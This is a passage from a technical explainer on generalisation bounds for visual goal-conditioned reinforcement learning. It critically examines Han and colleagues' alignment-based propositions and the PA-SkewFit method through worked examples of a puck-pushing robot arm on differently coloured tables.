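Suppose the test table is red. Both states produce the image "red, red", so the blocks overlap and disjointness fails. No encoder can recover the position, and a policy that sees only the current image has to treat both states alike. Its best possible score is J = 0.75. The agent with the wrong decoder gets the same score on the blue table, so the score alone isn't enough to tell the two problems apart. A better encoder could fix only the one on the blue table.

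Memory can help, as it does in POMDPs generally. An agent that knows the puck starts on the left can switch once, then stay, and score 0.995 without using the image. If the starting side were random, memory would not help, and every policy would score 0.5.

A real red puck on a red table would still have a faint edge or shadow, so the blocks might not overlap, but camera noise can make them overlap even when the puck is easy to see. In practice, the blocks don't seem to need to be exactly disjoint. In a 2021 experiment, Efroni and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the observation, so any state could produce any observation. Their algorithm still learned to identify the states accurately.

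#### An object that hides the puck

Suppose instead that a grey box stands between the camera and the right half of an oak table. The two images become "red, grey" and "oak, grey". They still differ, so disjointness holds, and a puck that isn't visible must be on the right. But if there were a third position behind the box, the two hidden positions would produce the same image and the assumption would fail.

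The agent then can't correctly estimate how well it is doing. Suppose the two hidden positions are equally likely and lie ten and fifty steps from the goal. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, their values are 0.90 and 0.61, so any single estimate is wrong by about 0.15 or more on average. Zhang and colleagues give a general lower bound on this kind of error, which multiplies the smallest difference between two states' values by the probability of mistaking the state.

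The arm itself often hides the puck. This happens in every environment, including the training ones, so it also lowers the training score. A box on the table in the puck's path would break a different assumption, that all environments share the same dynamics.

#### A background that reveals the goal

Finally, suppose that during training the goal is always L on the oak table and R on the white one. Every image still identifies its state, so disjointness holds and the invariant optimal policy still exists. But the environment and the goal are no longer drawn separately, as the framework assumes. An agent can now ignore the goal it receives and move the puck left on oak and right on white. In training it scores 0.995, the same as the optimal policy. If the goals are then drawn independently of the tables, it pursues the wrong goal half the time, and J falls to 0.5 even though it trained on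 both tables.

This can happen by accident. An agent that picks its goals from images it has already collected will pick different goals on different tables if it has explored the tables unequally.

Whether such a background is spurious depends on whether the agent has another way to learn the goal. Ortiz and colleagues include maze tasks in which a green sphere marks the goal, and versions that hide the sphere. They count the goal's location as part of the state, so in the hidden versions the image no longer identifies the state. If the wall texture happened to indicate the sphere's location, an agent with no other information about the goal would need to use the texture.

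## What does the theory prove about performance in an unseen environment?

The GBMDP's assumptions guarantee that a good policy exists, but an agent can still learn the wrong decoder and fail on a new table. Han and colleagues therefore adapted a well-known bound for classifiers to prove an upper limit on how much an agent can lose in a new environment (Proposition 1).

### The bound for classifiers

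In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) asked when a classifier trained in one domain, the source S, will also work in another, the target T. A classifier h labels each input 0 or 1. Its error rate is ε_S(h) in the source and ε_T(h) in the target, and ε_S(h, h′) is the fraction of source inputs on which classifiers h and h′ disagree.

The first bound adds the variation divergence to the source error. This divergence is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to the same event. The bound is useless for the pushing task. The oak-table and white-table domains share no images, so the divergence takes its maximum value, 2, and the bound exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate.

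The remedy is to count a difference between domains only if it matters to some pair of classifiers in the class H that the learner chooses from:

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · sup |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|,

where the supremum (in effect, the maximum) runs over all pairs h, h′ in H. Two domains are far apart in this sense only if some pair of classifiers mostly agrees in one and mostly disagrees in the other. The bound is then

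ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

Here λ is the combined error, source plus target, of the classifier h\* in H for which that sum is smallest. The proof takes three steps:

1. If h mislabels a target input, then either h\* mislabels it too or the two disagree on it. So ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h\*) + ε_T(h, h\*).
2. By the definition of the divergence, ε_T(h, h\*) ≤ ε_S(h, h\*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T).
3. If h and h\* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong there. So ε_S(h, h\*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*).

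Adding these up gives the bound. The argument doesn't depend on what the inputs are, so it transfers easily to policies.

### From wrong labels to wrong actions

Han and colleagues replace the true label with the action of π_G, an optimal policy that acts the same way in every environment. Because policies assign probabilities to actions, Han and colleagues measure disagreement by the total variation distance D_TV. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of actions. If one policy pushes left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, and both otherwise push right, the distance is 0.3.

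They then average this distance over images and goals:

ε^ρ(π₁ ‖ π₂) = 𝔼_ρ [ D_TV(π₁(· | x, g), π₂(· | x, g)) ].

The distribution ρ is an occupancy measure, which records how often a policy sees each image while pursuing each goal, with later steps discounted. The counterpart of the classifier divergence is the ΠΔΠ-divergence,

d(ρ, ρ′) = sup |ε^ρ(π ‖ π′) − ε^ρ′(π ‖ π′)|,

where the supremum runs over all pairs of policies in Π, the class of policies that the agent's network could represent. It lies between 0 and 1. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the same three steps give Lemma 2: for any policy π in Π,

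ε^t(π ‖ π_G) ≤ ε^s(π ‖ π_G) + d(ρ^s, ρ^t) + λ_{s,t},

with s for a training environment and t for the new one. As before, λ_{s,t} is the smallest combined disagreement with π_G that any single policy in the class achieves.

### From wrong actions to lost return

A classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect the next photograph, but a wrong push moves the puck and changes everything the arm sees afterwards. Lemma 1 accounts for this. For any two policies in the same environment e,

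|J^e(π₁) − J^e(π₂)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · ε^ρ(π₁ ‖ π₂),

where ρ is the occupancy measure of π₁.

The proof compares how likely the puck is to be at the goal at step T under π₁ and π₂, using hybrid agents that follow π₁ for the first t steps and π₂ from then on. The hybrid with t = 0 is π₂, and the hybrid with t = T behaves exactly like π₁ until step T. Neighbouring hybrids follow different policies at only one step, and Han and colleagues show that this changes the probability at step T by at most twice the average D_TV at the step where they differ. A different action at step t can affect every later step, and the total weight of those steps in J is (1 − γ)(γ^(t+1) + γ^(t+2) + …) = γ^(t+1). Summing over t gives the lemma.

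The factor of 2 is unnecessary. If two policies' action probabilities differ by a total variation distance of 0.3, the probability of any later event can differ by at most 0.3, so a constant of γ/(1 − γ) is enough. This smaller constant can't be improved in general. Suppose the puck starts at its goal, the best action is always to leave it there, and one wrong action knocks it off the table permanently. When γ = 0.99, an agent that takes the wrong action with probability 0.0001 at each step loses 0.0098 of its score, and the smaller constant gives a limit of 0.0099.

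The division by 1 − γ accounts for the harm early mistakes do to later steps, which the bound of Lyu and colleagues leaves out. The proof of Lemma 1 also requires the probability of being at the goal to be at most 1. That holds if the table is divided into finitely many cells. For continuous positions, J becomes a probability density, which can exceed 1, and the proof no longer works as written.

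### Several training tables

Applying Lemma 2 to each of the N training environments and averaging the results gives a bound that contains the average distance from the training environments to the new one. Han and colleagues split this distance into two parts, following *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang, 2021), which studied classifiers.

Let δ be the largest ΠΔΠ-divergence between any two training environments. The characteristic set B contains every distribution of images and goals that lies within δ of all the training distributions. Any mixture of the training distributions belongs to it, such as one that shows oak half the time and white the other half. Let ρ̃ be the member of B closest to the new environment's distribution ρ^t. The triangle inequality then bounds each training environment's distance to the new one by δ + d(ρ̃, ρ^t),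 and Lemma 1 turns the result into a statement about return. This is the formal version of Proposition 1:

J^t(π_G) − J^t(π) ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · [ (1/N) Σᵢ ε^eᵢ(π ‖ π_G) + λ + δ + d(ρ̃, ρ^t) ].

The left side is how much worse the trained policy π performs in the new environment than the optimal policy. The training distributions describe the observations π receives, while ρ^t describes those π_G would receive on the new table. The two policies visit different states, so the last term could be positive even if the tables looked identical.

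**Training error** is the first term in the brackets. It measures how differently the arm and the optimal policy π_G push on the training tables, in the situations the arm reaches. A small training error implies a good training score, but a good score can come with a large training error. If two routes to the target are equally short and the arm takes one while π_G takes the other, the two policies differ completely at that point, but the arm's score is no lower. Total variation distance also ignores how similar two actions are, so a policy that always pushes at 1.00 cm per second and one that always pushes at 1.01 cm per second are at the maximum distance of 1.

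**The error of the best policy in the class** is λ. Han and colleagues take the policy π\* in Π that is closest to π_G on the training tables, then add its average disagreement with π_G on those tables to its disagreement with π_G on the new table. Ben-David and colleagues choose h\* to minimise the sum over both domains, so λ as Han and colleagues define it is at least as large. If the encoder blurs the image so much that neighbouring puck positions look the same, no policy in the class can push accurately, and λ is large however long the arm trains.

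δ is the **disagreement among the training environments**. Suppose the class includes one policy that pushes correctly on every table and another that pushes correctly on oak but always does the opposite on white. The two policies agree on oak but not on white, so δ is close to 1. This holds even if the arm follows neither policy, as long as its network could represent both, and a network that receives the table's colour probably could.

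The last term, d(ρ̃, ρ^t), is the **distance to the new environment**. It is large if two policies agree on the training tables, or on anything equivalent to a mixture of them, but disagree on the fourth. Han and colleagues point out that it is small if the training environments are diverse.

However, diversity also raises δ. For a given agent and class of policies, the sum δ + d(ρ̃, ρ^t) is never smaller with several training tables than with any one of them alone. Since ρ̃ is within δ of every training distribution, the sum is at least the distance from the new table to the *furthest* training table. With a single training table, δ is zero and the sum is just that table's distance to the new one. The split separates what depends on the training tables from what depends on the new one, but it can't tighten the bound.

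More training environments clearly helped in Song and colleagues' one-push task by reducing the weight the learned policy put on the background. Proposition 1 does not reflect this benefit because its last two terms use the worst pair of policies in the class, regardless of which policy training selects.

### How small the terms have to be

In a finite state space, J lies between 0 and 1, so no agent can lose more than 1, and a bound of 1 or more is vacuous. With γ = 0.99, the constant 2γ/(1 − γ) is 198, so Proposition 1 is informative only if the four terms add up to less than 1/198, or about 0.005. The informal version in Han and colleagues' main text omits the constant, which makes the bound look far stronger than it is.

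| γ | Constant | Sum of terms needed for a non-vacuous bound | Sum of terms needed to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | below 0.056 | 0.0056 |
| 0.95 | 38 | below 0.026 | 0.0026 |
| 0.99 | 198 | below 0.0051 | 0.00051 |
| 0.999 | 1,998 | below 0.00050 | 0.000050 |

Removing the unnecessary factor of 2 would double these allowances, which changes little. For deterministic policies, 0.005 corresponds to one differing action in 200, and the sum of all four terms has to stay within it. If an arm follows π_G except that 1% of the time it picks one of four pushes at random, its training error alone is 0.0075, which already exceeds 0.005.

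We can compute every term for the two-position example from the previous section, with the blue table as the test environment. In the first two rows below, the class contains only two policies. One uses the correct decoder, and the other uses the wrong one, which always outputs "left" on the blue table. In the last two rows, the class contains every policy that depends only on the goal and the puck's true position.

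| Agent | Training error | λ | δ | Distance to blue table | Bound on loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decoder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 98 | 0.25 |
| Correct decoder, same class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 98 | 0 |
| Correct decoder, position-only class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, but takes the wrong action 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 3.9 | 0.0099 |

In the first row, the bound is useful for diagnosis, although its numerical value, 98, is meaningless. The two policies act identically on oak and white, so the first three terms are zero and the whole problem lies in the distance to the blue table. When the goal is on the right, the policies disagree at every step after the first, which gives 0.99, or 0.495 when averaged over the two goals.

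The agent in the second row makes no mistakes on the blue table, but it gets the same bound because the supremum is taken over every policy in the class, including the wrong one. We therefore can't use Proposition 1 to tell an agent that will fail on the new table from one that won't. In the third row, the class excludes every policy that responds to the table, so the bound is exactly zero, which is correct.

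In the fourth row, the agent sees perfectly but sometimes makes a mistake. The bound is about 400 times the actual loss because the agent can undo a mistake at the next step in this world, whereas Lemma 1 also covers permanent mistakes.

Proposition 1 proves that if all four terms shrink to zero, the loss in the new environment does too. It gives no lower bound on the loss, so a large sum of the terms does not predict failure. While the sum stays far above 0.005, reducing one of the terms has no proven effect on return.

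### Which terms anyone can measure

Training error involves only the training tables, but computing it requires π_G, which nobody has in a realistic task. Han and colleagues infer from the agent's training results that this error is almost zero. On the pushing task, their agent's average final puck distance on the training tables was 0.060, against 0.054 for an agent trained on a single environment. This is good evidence that the agent pushes well, but it doesn't show that its actions match those of π_G to within half a percent, as the bound requires.

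Measuring λ also requires π_G and the new table. Ben-David and colleagues, who faced the same problem with classifiers, note that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ would not need to adapt a source classifier. Likewise, a researcher who can run the simulated arm on the fourth table can measure its return there directly.

The other two terms contain a supremum over all pairs of policies. Finding a pair that agrees on oak and disagrees on white gives only a lower bound on δ, while a guarantee needs an upper bound. Ben-David and colleagues approximated the divergence between domains by training a linear classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. They acknowledge that this gives a lower bound, and that computing the upper bound they need is intractable even for linear classifiers. *ODD* (2025), a paper on predicting a model's performance under distribution shift,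 likewise says that such bounds rarely yield a direct estimate of target performance because the divergence is hard to estimate. Han and colleagues concede that the terms involving the new environment are hard to quantify without reference to a particular task.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, made the problem easier by bounding the error of one trained classifier instead of a whole class. They keep that classifier fixed and train a second one, the critic, to agree with it on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. If even the critic can't produce much extra disagreement on the target, they assume that the true labels don't either. Across 11 image datasets, the more cautious version of their bound held for every shift they tested, but its error estimates were off by 0.28 on average. A tighter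 version held for 98.9% of shifts and was off by 0.15. (Both results exclude networks trained to make the domains look alike.)

A similar test for policies would avoid the problem in the second row of the table, where a policy that the agent doesn't follow makes the bound useless. But the test would need images from the new table, which domain generalisation does not allow. It would also have to be far more precise, because 0.15 is about thirty times the total that Proposition 1 allows at γ = 0.99.

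The search for a critic can also miss the largest disagreement. Disagreement is all or nothing, so gradient descent can't maximise it directly, and researchers optimise a smooth substitute instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that two existing substitutes, including Rosenfeld and Garg's, can be optimised perfectly without reaching the largest true disagreement. Their own substitute found a larger value in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested, which suggests that earlier estimates were often too low.

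### What a loose bound is still good for

Ben-David and colleagues tested whether their bound follows the same trends as the actual error, though they did not expect its values to be accurate. They trained classifiers to label Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products, such as books and DVDs, as the sources. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above 0.5, so the bound was higher than the error rate of random guessing. Sources with a larger estimated distance from clothing still led to higher test error. Ben-David and colleagues also used the bound to choose how heavily to weight a small set of labelled clothing reviews against the larger source data, and the weight that minimised the bound gave low test error.

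This supports using a loose bound as a guide, but the evidence is for an approximation of the bound. The approximation omits λ, which was negligible for these reviews, and replaces the divergence with a lower estimate. Han and colleagues report no comparable test for policies, which would compare the value of the whole bound with the loss in new environments.

The classifier bound has also inspired new training methods. Based on this bound, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) proposes keeping the source error low while learning a representation that makes source and target as hard to distinguish as possible. In the version that Sicilia and colleagues describe, a second network learns to predict the domain from the representation, and the encoder learns to make those predictions less accurate.

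Reducing one term of the bound can increase another. In the two-position example, an encoder that turns every image into the same vector would make δ and the distance to the new table zero, because no policy could respond to the table. But no policy could respond to the puck either, so training error and λ would rise. Sicilia and colleagues cite a proof that any representation that discards information raises the classifier version of λ. They add that nobody knows by how much in practice, and they assume that it stays small. An encoder for an arm that should ignore the table is meant to discard information about the table, but it may also discard information about the puck.

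Training a network on a term also makes that term less reliable as evidence. When Rosenfeld and Garg applied the tighter version of their bound to networks trained to make domains indistinguishable, it held for only 75% of shifts, compared with 98.9% for other networks. Such training suppresses the disagreement that the critic is trained to find, even where the classifier still makes errors.

Sicilia and colleagues raise another objection that applies directly to the arm. The original bound justifies making the source resemble the *target*, but domain generalisation methods have no target data, so they make the sources resemble one another. The original bound has no term for the difference between sources. The version for several sources includes one, called δ in Proposition 1. Han and colleagues try to reduce δ through perfect alignment, in which the encoder gives all training images of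 a state the same vector and different states different vectors. Perfect alignment removes δ and the training part of λ, but leaves the two quantities that depend on the new table: how far π\* departs from the optimal policy there, and the distance d(ρ̃, ρ^t).

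## Does alignment in the training environments carry over to new ones?

Perfect alignment is a condition on the encoder alone. Han and colleagues call an encoder Φ perfectly aligned over a set of environments if, for any environments e and e′ in the set and any states s and s′,

Φ(xᵉ(s)) = Φ(xᵉ′(s′)) if and only if s = s′.

The "if" half requires all images of one state to give the same vector, however the table looks, and the "only if" half requires different states to give different vectors. A constant encoder, like the one in the previous section, meets the first requirement but not the second. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) that, for some choices of labels, every classifier using such an encoder is wrong on at least half of the target inputs. An encoder that outputs both the puck's position and the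 table's colour meets the second requirement but fails the first, because it gives the same state a different vector for each table colour.

*Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) still trains a robot policy to represent images of the same state and goal similarly when the viewpoint or lighting differs. It also trains the policy to represent different states or goals differently, even when their images look alike.

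### How alignment enters the bound

A trained network will not meet the condition exactly, so Han and colleagues also define an approximate form. An encoder is (η, ψ)-perfectly aligned if

- ‖Φ(xᵉ(s)) − Φ(xᵉ′(s))‖ ≤ η, so changing the table moves the vector by at most η;
- ‖Φ(xᵉ(s)) − Φ(xᵉ′(s′))‖ ≥ ψ‖s − s′‖, so changing the state moves the vector by at least ψ times the distance between the states.

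Suppose η is 0.02 and ψ is 0.5 per centimetre. Changing the table then moves the vector by at most 0.02, while moving the puck one centimetre moves it by at least 0.5. Changing the table therefore affects the vector no more than moving the puck by η/ψ = 0.04 cm does.

Proposition 2 applies this to policies that receive the image only through Φ. The "if" half removes δ, the disagreement among training environments. When oak and white images of a state give the same vector, every policy in the class acts the same on both tables, so the puck moves the same way on both and any two policies disagree equally often on each. The "only if" half removes the training part of λ. Because each state has its own vector, some policy in the class can recover the state and copy the optimal policy π_G on every training table.

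With approximate alignment, small errors remain. Let L be the most that the policy's action probabilities can change per unit change in the vector. A policy's actions on two tables can then differ by up to ηL. Comparing two policies counts this difference twice, and different actions also take the arm to different states, which adds up to ηL · γ/(1 − γ). This makes δ at most (2 + γ/(1 − γ))ηL, and the training part of λ is at most ηL. The formal version of Proposition 2 is therefore

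J^t(π_G) − J^t(π) ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · [ (E) + (3 + γ/(1 − γ)) ηL + (t) ],

where (E) is the training error and (t) = ε^t(π\* ‖ π_G) + d(ρ̃, ρ^t) collects everything that depends on the new table.

With γ = 0.99, the factor outside the brackets is 198 and the one inside is 102, so the bound multiplies the alignment error ηL by 198 × 102 = 20,196. The proof also requires π_G to change with the state at a rate of at most Lψ. If the table is divided into 1 cm cells and two neighbouring cells require different pushes, Lψ is at least 1 per centimetre, so ηL is at least η/ψ in centimetres. For the encoder above, η/ψ is 0.04 cm, which adds at least 808 to the bound. The bound is vacuous unless it is below 1, and bringing this term alone below 1 would require η/ψ to be under half a thousandth of a millimetre. The informal version in the main text omits this term because it describes a limit in which η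 shrinks much faster than L grows.

Even exact alignment in training does not control (t). Proposition 2 requires policies to be smooth only over vectors that training images can produce, so two policies in the class can agree on all of those vectors and take opposite actions on every other vector. If a share p of the images that π_G would see on the new table map to vectors that no training image produces, the distance d(ρ̃, ρ^t) is at least p. At γ = 0.99, the bound becomes vacuous once p passes about 0.5%. A network with real-valued outputs will rarely reproduce a training vector exactly on an unfamiliar table, so in practice p is likely to be close to 1.

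### An encoder that finds the arm by its brightness

An encoder that is perfectly aligned in training can still confuse the states on a new table, even when it outputs only vectors seen in training.

In a toy reaching task, the state is just the gripper's position. The image is a row of five pixels, and the gripper covers one of them. The gripper has brightness 0.8, the three training tables have brightness 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the new table is white, with brightness 1. One encoder outputs the position of the brightest pixel, or the leftmost one if several tie. A second outputs the position of the pixel that differs from the other four.

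| Gripper's true position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest pixel, all three training tables | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Brightest pixel, white table | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd pixel out, all four tables | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Both encoders are perfectly aligned over the training tables, with η = 0 and ψ = 1. They give the same vectors there, and therefore the same policy, return and value of any alignment loss, so nothing in the training data separates them. The white table also satisfies the GBMDP's assumptions, since every image still shows exactly where the gripper is.

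At each step, the gripper can move one pixel left or right or stay put. Starting positions and goals are random, and γ = 0.99. The policy uses the encoder's output to move the gripper towards the goal. On the training tables it scores J = 0.984, the best possible. On the white table, the brightness encoder usually places the gripper at the left edge, so for most goals the policy moves it right until it reaches the right edge. J falls to 0.239, barely above the 0.2 that the gripper would score by never moving.

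This is consistent with Proposition 2. Training error and alignment error are both zero, so the bound is 198 × (t). The first part of (t), the disagreement with π_G on the white table, is 0.992, so the bound is at least 196, well above the actual loss of 0.745.

Including a white table in the training environments would have shown that the brightness encoder was wrong, because the encoder would have given the same position different vectors on different tables. More varied tables therefore rule out more wrong encoders. The KAGE-Bench agents that trained on a plain black background and failed on almost every other background may have learned a similar rule, but Cherepanov and colleagues did not examine their representations.

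### What would make invariance carry over

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) identifies a need for assumptions and theorems about when invariance across training environments implies invariance across all environments. It requires that an underlying invariance exist and that the training environments be diverse enough to reveal it.

In *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) make this an explicit assumption for classifiers. They measure how much a feature's distribution for a given label differs between domains (its variation) and how well the feature separates the labels (its informativeness). They then assume an expansion function, which caps a feature's variation over all domains given its variation over the training domains. The cap is zero when the training variation is zero, so an informative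 feature that doesn't vary between training domains can't vary between any domains. Under this assumption, they prove that the extra error in unseen domains shrinks to zero as the training variation does.

This assumption rules out any class of features that includes the brightness encoder. The encoder has zero variation in training and identifies every position, but it changes on the white table, so no expansion function exists for such a class. Ye and colleagues give a similar example of a problem they call unlearnable, in which images of one digit always have a red background in training and images of another always have a blue one, but the colours swap elsewhere.

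Real features may behave better than these constructed ones. Ye and colleagues computed the variation of about two million features from thousands of networks trained on Office-Home, an image-classification dataset. Some uninformative features hardly varied in the training domains but varied considerably in unseen domains. For features above a modest level of informativeness, the researchers could draw an expansion function, but this required data from the unseen domains, so the function can't serve as a guarantee before deployment. Selecting models for low variation as well as validation accuracy helped a little, raising accuracy in unseen domains from 84.9% to 86.6% on PACS and by less on two other datasets.

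Invariance also failed to carry over in some experiments with classifiers. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) tested whether a linear classifier could predict an image's domain from its representation. On a version of Colored MNIST in which each domain assigns its own colours to the digits, every algorithm made the training domains indistinguishable. Unseen domains usually remained easy to distinguish, and the error in classifying their digits was usually above 0.8. With a strong enough penalty on domain information, one method achieved invariance across all the domains, and its error was 0.09 on both training and unseen data.

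The same researchers found a different problem in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Invariance extended to unseen hospitals, but as it increased, the representation often became less useful for detecting tumours in those hospitals' images. A classifier built on a frozen, pretrained network had an error of 0.077 on the test hospital, compared with 0.287 for a network trained from scratch in the ordinary way, even though the pretrained network's representation could still be used to identify the hospital. The two networks also differed in design, so invariance may not explain the whole gap. Galstyan and colleagues conclude that invariant representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. They tested for alignment of whole domains or classes, which is a weaker condition than Han and colleagues' alignment of individual states.

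### What Proposition 4 assumes

In Proposition 4, Han and colleagues bound (t) with the help of two strong assumptions. The encoder must be (η_t, ψ_t)-perfectly aligned over *all* environments, including the new one, and the trained agent must visit every state in every training environment with probability at least ε. The policies must also be smooth over all environments. Then, with N training environments,

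(t) ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · N(E)/ε + 4η_t L + (E).

The factor N/ε comes from turning an average error into a bound for every state. The training error E is an average over the N environments and the agent's visits, so a serious mistake in a rarely visited state hardly affects it. If the agent visits each state with probability at least ε, its error in any one state of any one environment is at most NE/ε.

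Visiting probabilities sum to 1, so ε can't exceed 1 divided by the number of states, and N/ε grows at least in proportion to that number. N/ε is far larger for a good agent, because the proof needs the minimum to hold for each goal separately, and an agent that reaches its goal quickly spends nearly all its discounted time there. With random starting states and reliable actions, an optimal agent visits the state furthest from its goal only when it starts there, so the visiting probability for that state is (1 − γ) divided by the number of states. The table shows the result for three training environments and γ = 0.99.

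| States | N/ε if visits were spread evenly | N/ε for the optimal agent | Training error needed for a non-vacuous bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 1,500 | below 1 in 59 million |
| 100 | 300 | 30,000 | below 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 3,000,000 | below 1 in 118 billion |

Han and colleagues justify the assumption about visits by noting that Skew-Fit's practice goals become uniformly distributed over the state space. This makes it plausible that ε is positive, but not that it is large. If positions are continuous, the probability of any exact position is normally zero, so the assumption fails as written.

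The assumption about alignment matters more. If an encoder is aligned on the new table, a much shorter argument gives a stronger result. The induced state policy of Cherepanov and colleagues, which averages a policy's actions over the images of each state, differs between the new table and any training table e by at most η_t L in each state. By Lemma 1, the two returns then differ by at most 198 η_t L at γ = 0.99. The optimal policy scores the same on both tables, so

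J^t(π_G) − J^t(π) ≤ J^e(π_G) − J^e(π) + 198 η_t L.

This needs neither ε nor N. It uses the agent's shortfall in return on a training table, which a researcher can estimate, instead of the agent's disagreement with an unknown policy. Proposition 4 leads to a coefficient of 20,988 on η_t L, about a hundred times larger.

Either way, the result depends on η_t being small, which it isn't for the brightness encoder. With the gripper at position 5, the encoder outputs 5 on the training tables and 1 on the white one, so η_t is at least 4 even though η is 0. Lyu and colleagues identify the distance between training and test representations as the most critical factor, but their bound also takes that distance as given.

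Han and colleagues prove that alignment in training removes two terms of the bound and that alignment everywhere limits the loss on the new table, but they do not prove that alignment in training produces alignment everywhere. They support that link with experiments in which the latent error rate on unseen environments was lower after alignment training, and they describe perfect alignment as a heuristic.

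A different kind of theorem, in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), bounds the gap between a policy's return on the training levels and its return on the full distribution of levels. The bound depends on how much information the policy's representation carries about the level. It applies to average performance over a distribution that includes the training levels, whereas Han and colleagues want a guarantee for a particular new table.

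### Why matching whole distributions can mix up states

An agent that sees only images doesn't know which of them show the same state, which makes it hard to train an encoder for alignment. A common substitute is to match distributions, by training the encoder so that the vectors from images of the oak table are distributed like those from images of the white table. This works only if the agent visits the same states equally often on both tables.

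Suppose the puck is on the left in 80% of the oak images and 20% of the white ones. A perfectly aligned encoder would output the "left" vector for 80% of the oak images and 20% of the white ones, so the two distributions would differ. To make them match, the encoder has to give some left and right images the same vector.

The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues makes this precise for supervised domain adaptation, where a classifier h predicts a label Y from the representation Z:

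d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) + √ε_S + √ε_T.

Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions, which runs from 0 to 1, and ε_S and ε_T are the classifier's error rates in the source and target. The predictions depend only on Z, so they can't differ between domains by more than Z does. Any further difference between the true labels must therefore appear as errors. If the representations match exactly, it follows that

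ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ · d_JS(Y_S, Y_T)².

With the puck's side as the label, the squared distance in the example is 0.278, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.139. A direct count gives a stronger bound. If the representations match, the classifier must predict "left" for the same share q of images on both tables. Its error is then at least |0.8 − q| on oak and |0.2 − q| on white, and these add up to at least 0.6.

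Zhao and colleagues also trained digit classifiers with an adversarial method that matches representations across datasets whose digits occur in different proportions. Accuracy on the target dataset rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving. This pattern fits the theory, but the experiment doesn't isolate the unequal proportions as the cause.

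Equal visits remove the forced error but don't guarantee alignment. Suppose the puck is on each side half the time on both tables, and the encoder swaps left and right on the white table. The distributions match, yet any classifier that is right on the oak table is wrong on the white one. Zhao and colleagues construct a similar case in which the two error rates always add to 1. Their lower bound is 0 in this case, a weakness that *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) also points out. Matching can even be harmful when two domains only partly overlap. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples in which plain training on the source does better.

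These results carry over to the arm with one difference. In domain adaptation the target has no labels, so errors on it go undetected during training. The arm practises on all its training tables, so an encoder that mixes up states on one of them lowers the training score.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes matching representations separately for each label. For the arm, this would mean matching images of the same state, as perfect alignment requires. Aligned sampling, in which the arm replays one action sequence on every training table, approximates this without state labels. When Han and colleagues removed aligned sampling but kept the matching, the encoder mixed up different states and the agent learned poorly even on the training tables.

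## How does PA-SkewFit learn an aligned representation, and what did its experiments show?

Han and colleagues put perfect alignment into practice in an algorithm called PA-SkewFit, short for "perfect alignment for Skew-Fit". It changes how Skew-Fit, an existing goal-reaching agent, collects images and trains its encoder.

### Skew-Fit: practising rare goals

An agent that sets its own goals can end up practising only the easy ones. Early in training the arm seldom touches the puck, so most of the stored images show the puck where it started. An autoencoder trained on these images then proposes goals that leave the puck there. In *Skew-Fit*, Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019) observed this problem in Nair and colleagues' agent and corrected it by giving rare images more weight.

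The agent uses its variational autoencoder to estimate how common each stored image x is, written q(x), and resamples the images with weights q(x)^α, where α lies between −1 and 0. Suppose the puck is in the middle of the table in 90% of the images and in a corner in 10%. If the estimates are accurate, α = −1 makes the two positions equally common after resampling, and α = −½ gives 75% and 25%. The agent draws its practice goals from the resampled images and also trains the autoencoder on them, so the next set of goals is more varied.

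The method aims to maximise the mutual information between the goal G and the state S that the agent reaches:

I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S).

The first term, the entropy of the goals, is large when the goals are varied. The second is small when the final state reveals the agent's goal, as it does if the agent reliably reaches it. Reweighting increases the first term, and reinforcement learning reduces the second. Pong and colleagues prove that the goals approach a uniform distribution over the valid states, but only with unlimited samples, a well-behaved policy and autoencoder, and estimates q that tend to be higher for more common states.

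In the simulated pushing task, reweighting roughly halved the final distance between the puck and the target. When a real robot arm had to open a door, Nair and colleagues' agent began to open it only after five hours. With Skew-Fit, the arm succeeded almost every time after five and a half hours.

Reweighting is harder when the images show different tables, because an image can be rare due to its background. PA-SkewFit therefore stores the images from each training table separately and reweights each store on its own. It draws the arm's practice goals from the store for the current table, which also prevents the false rewards that arise when the goal image shows a different table.

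### Aligned sampling

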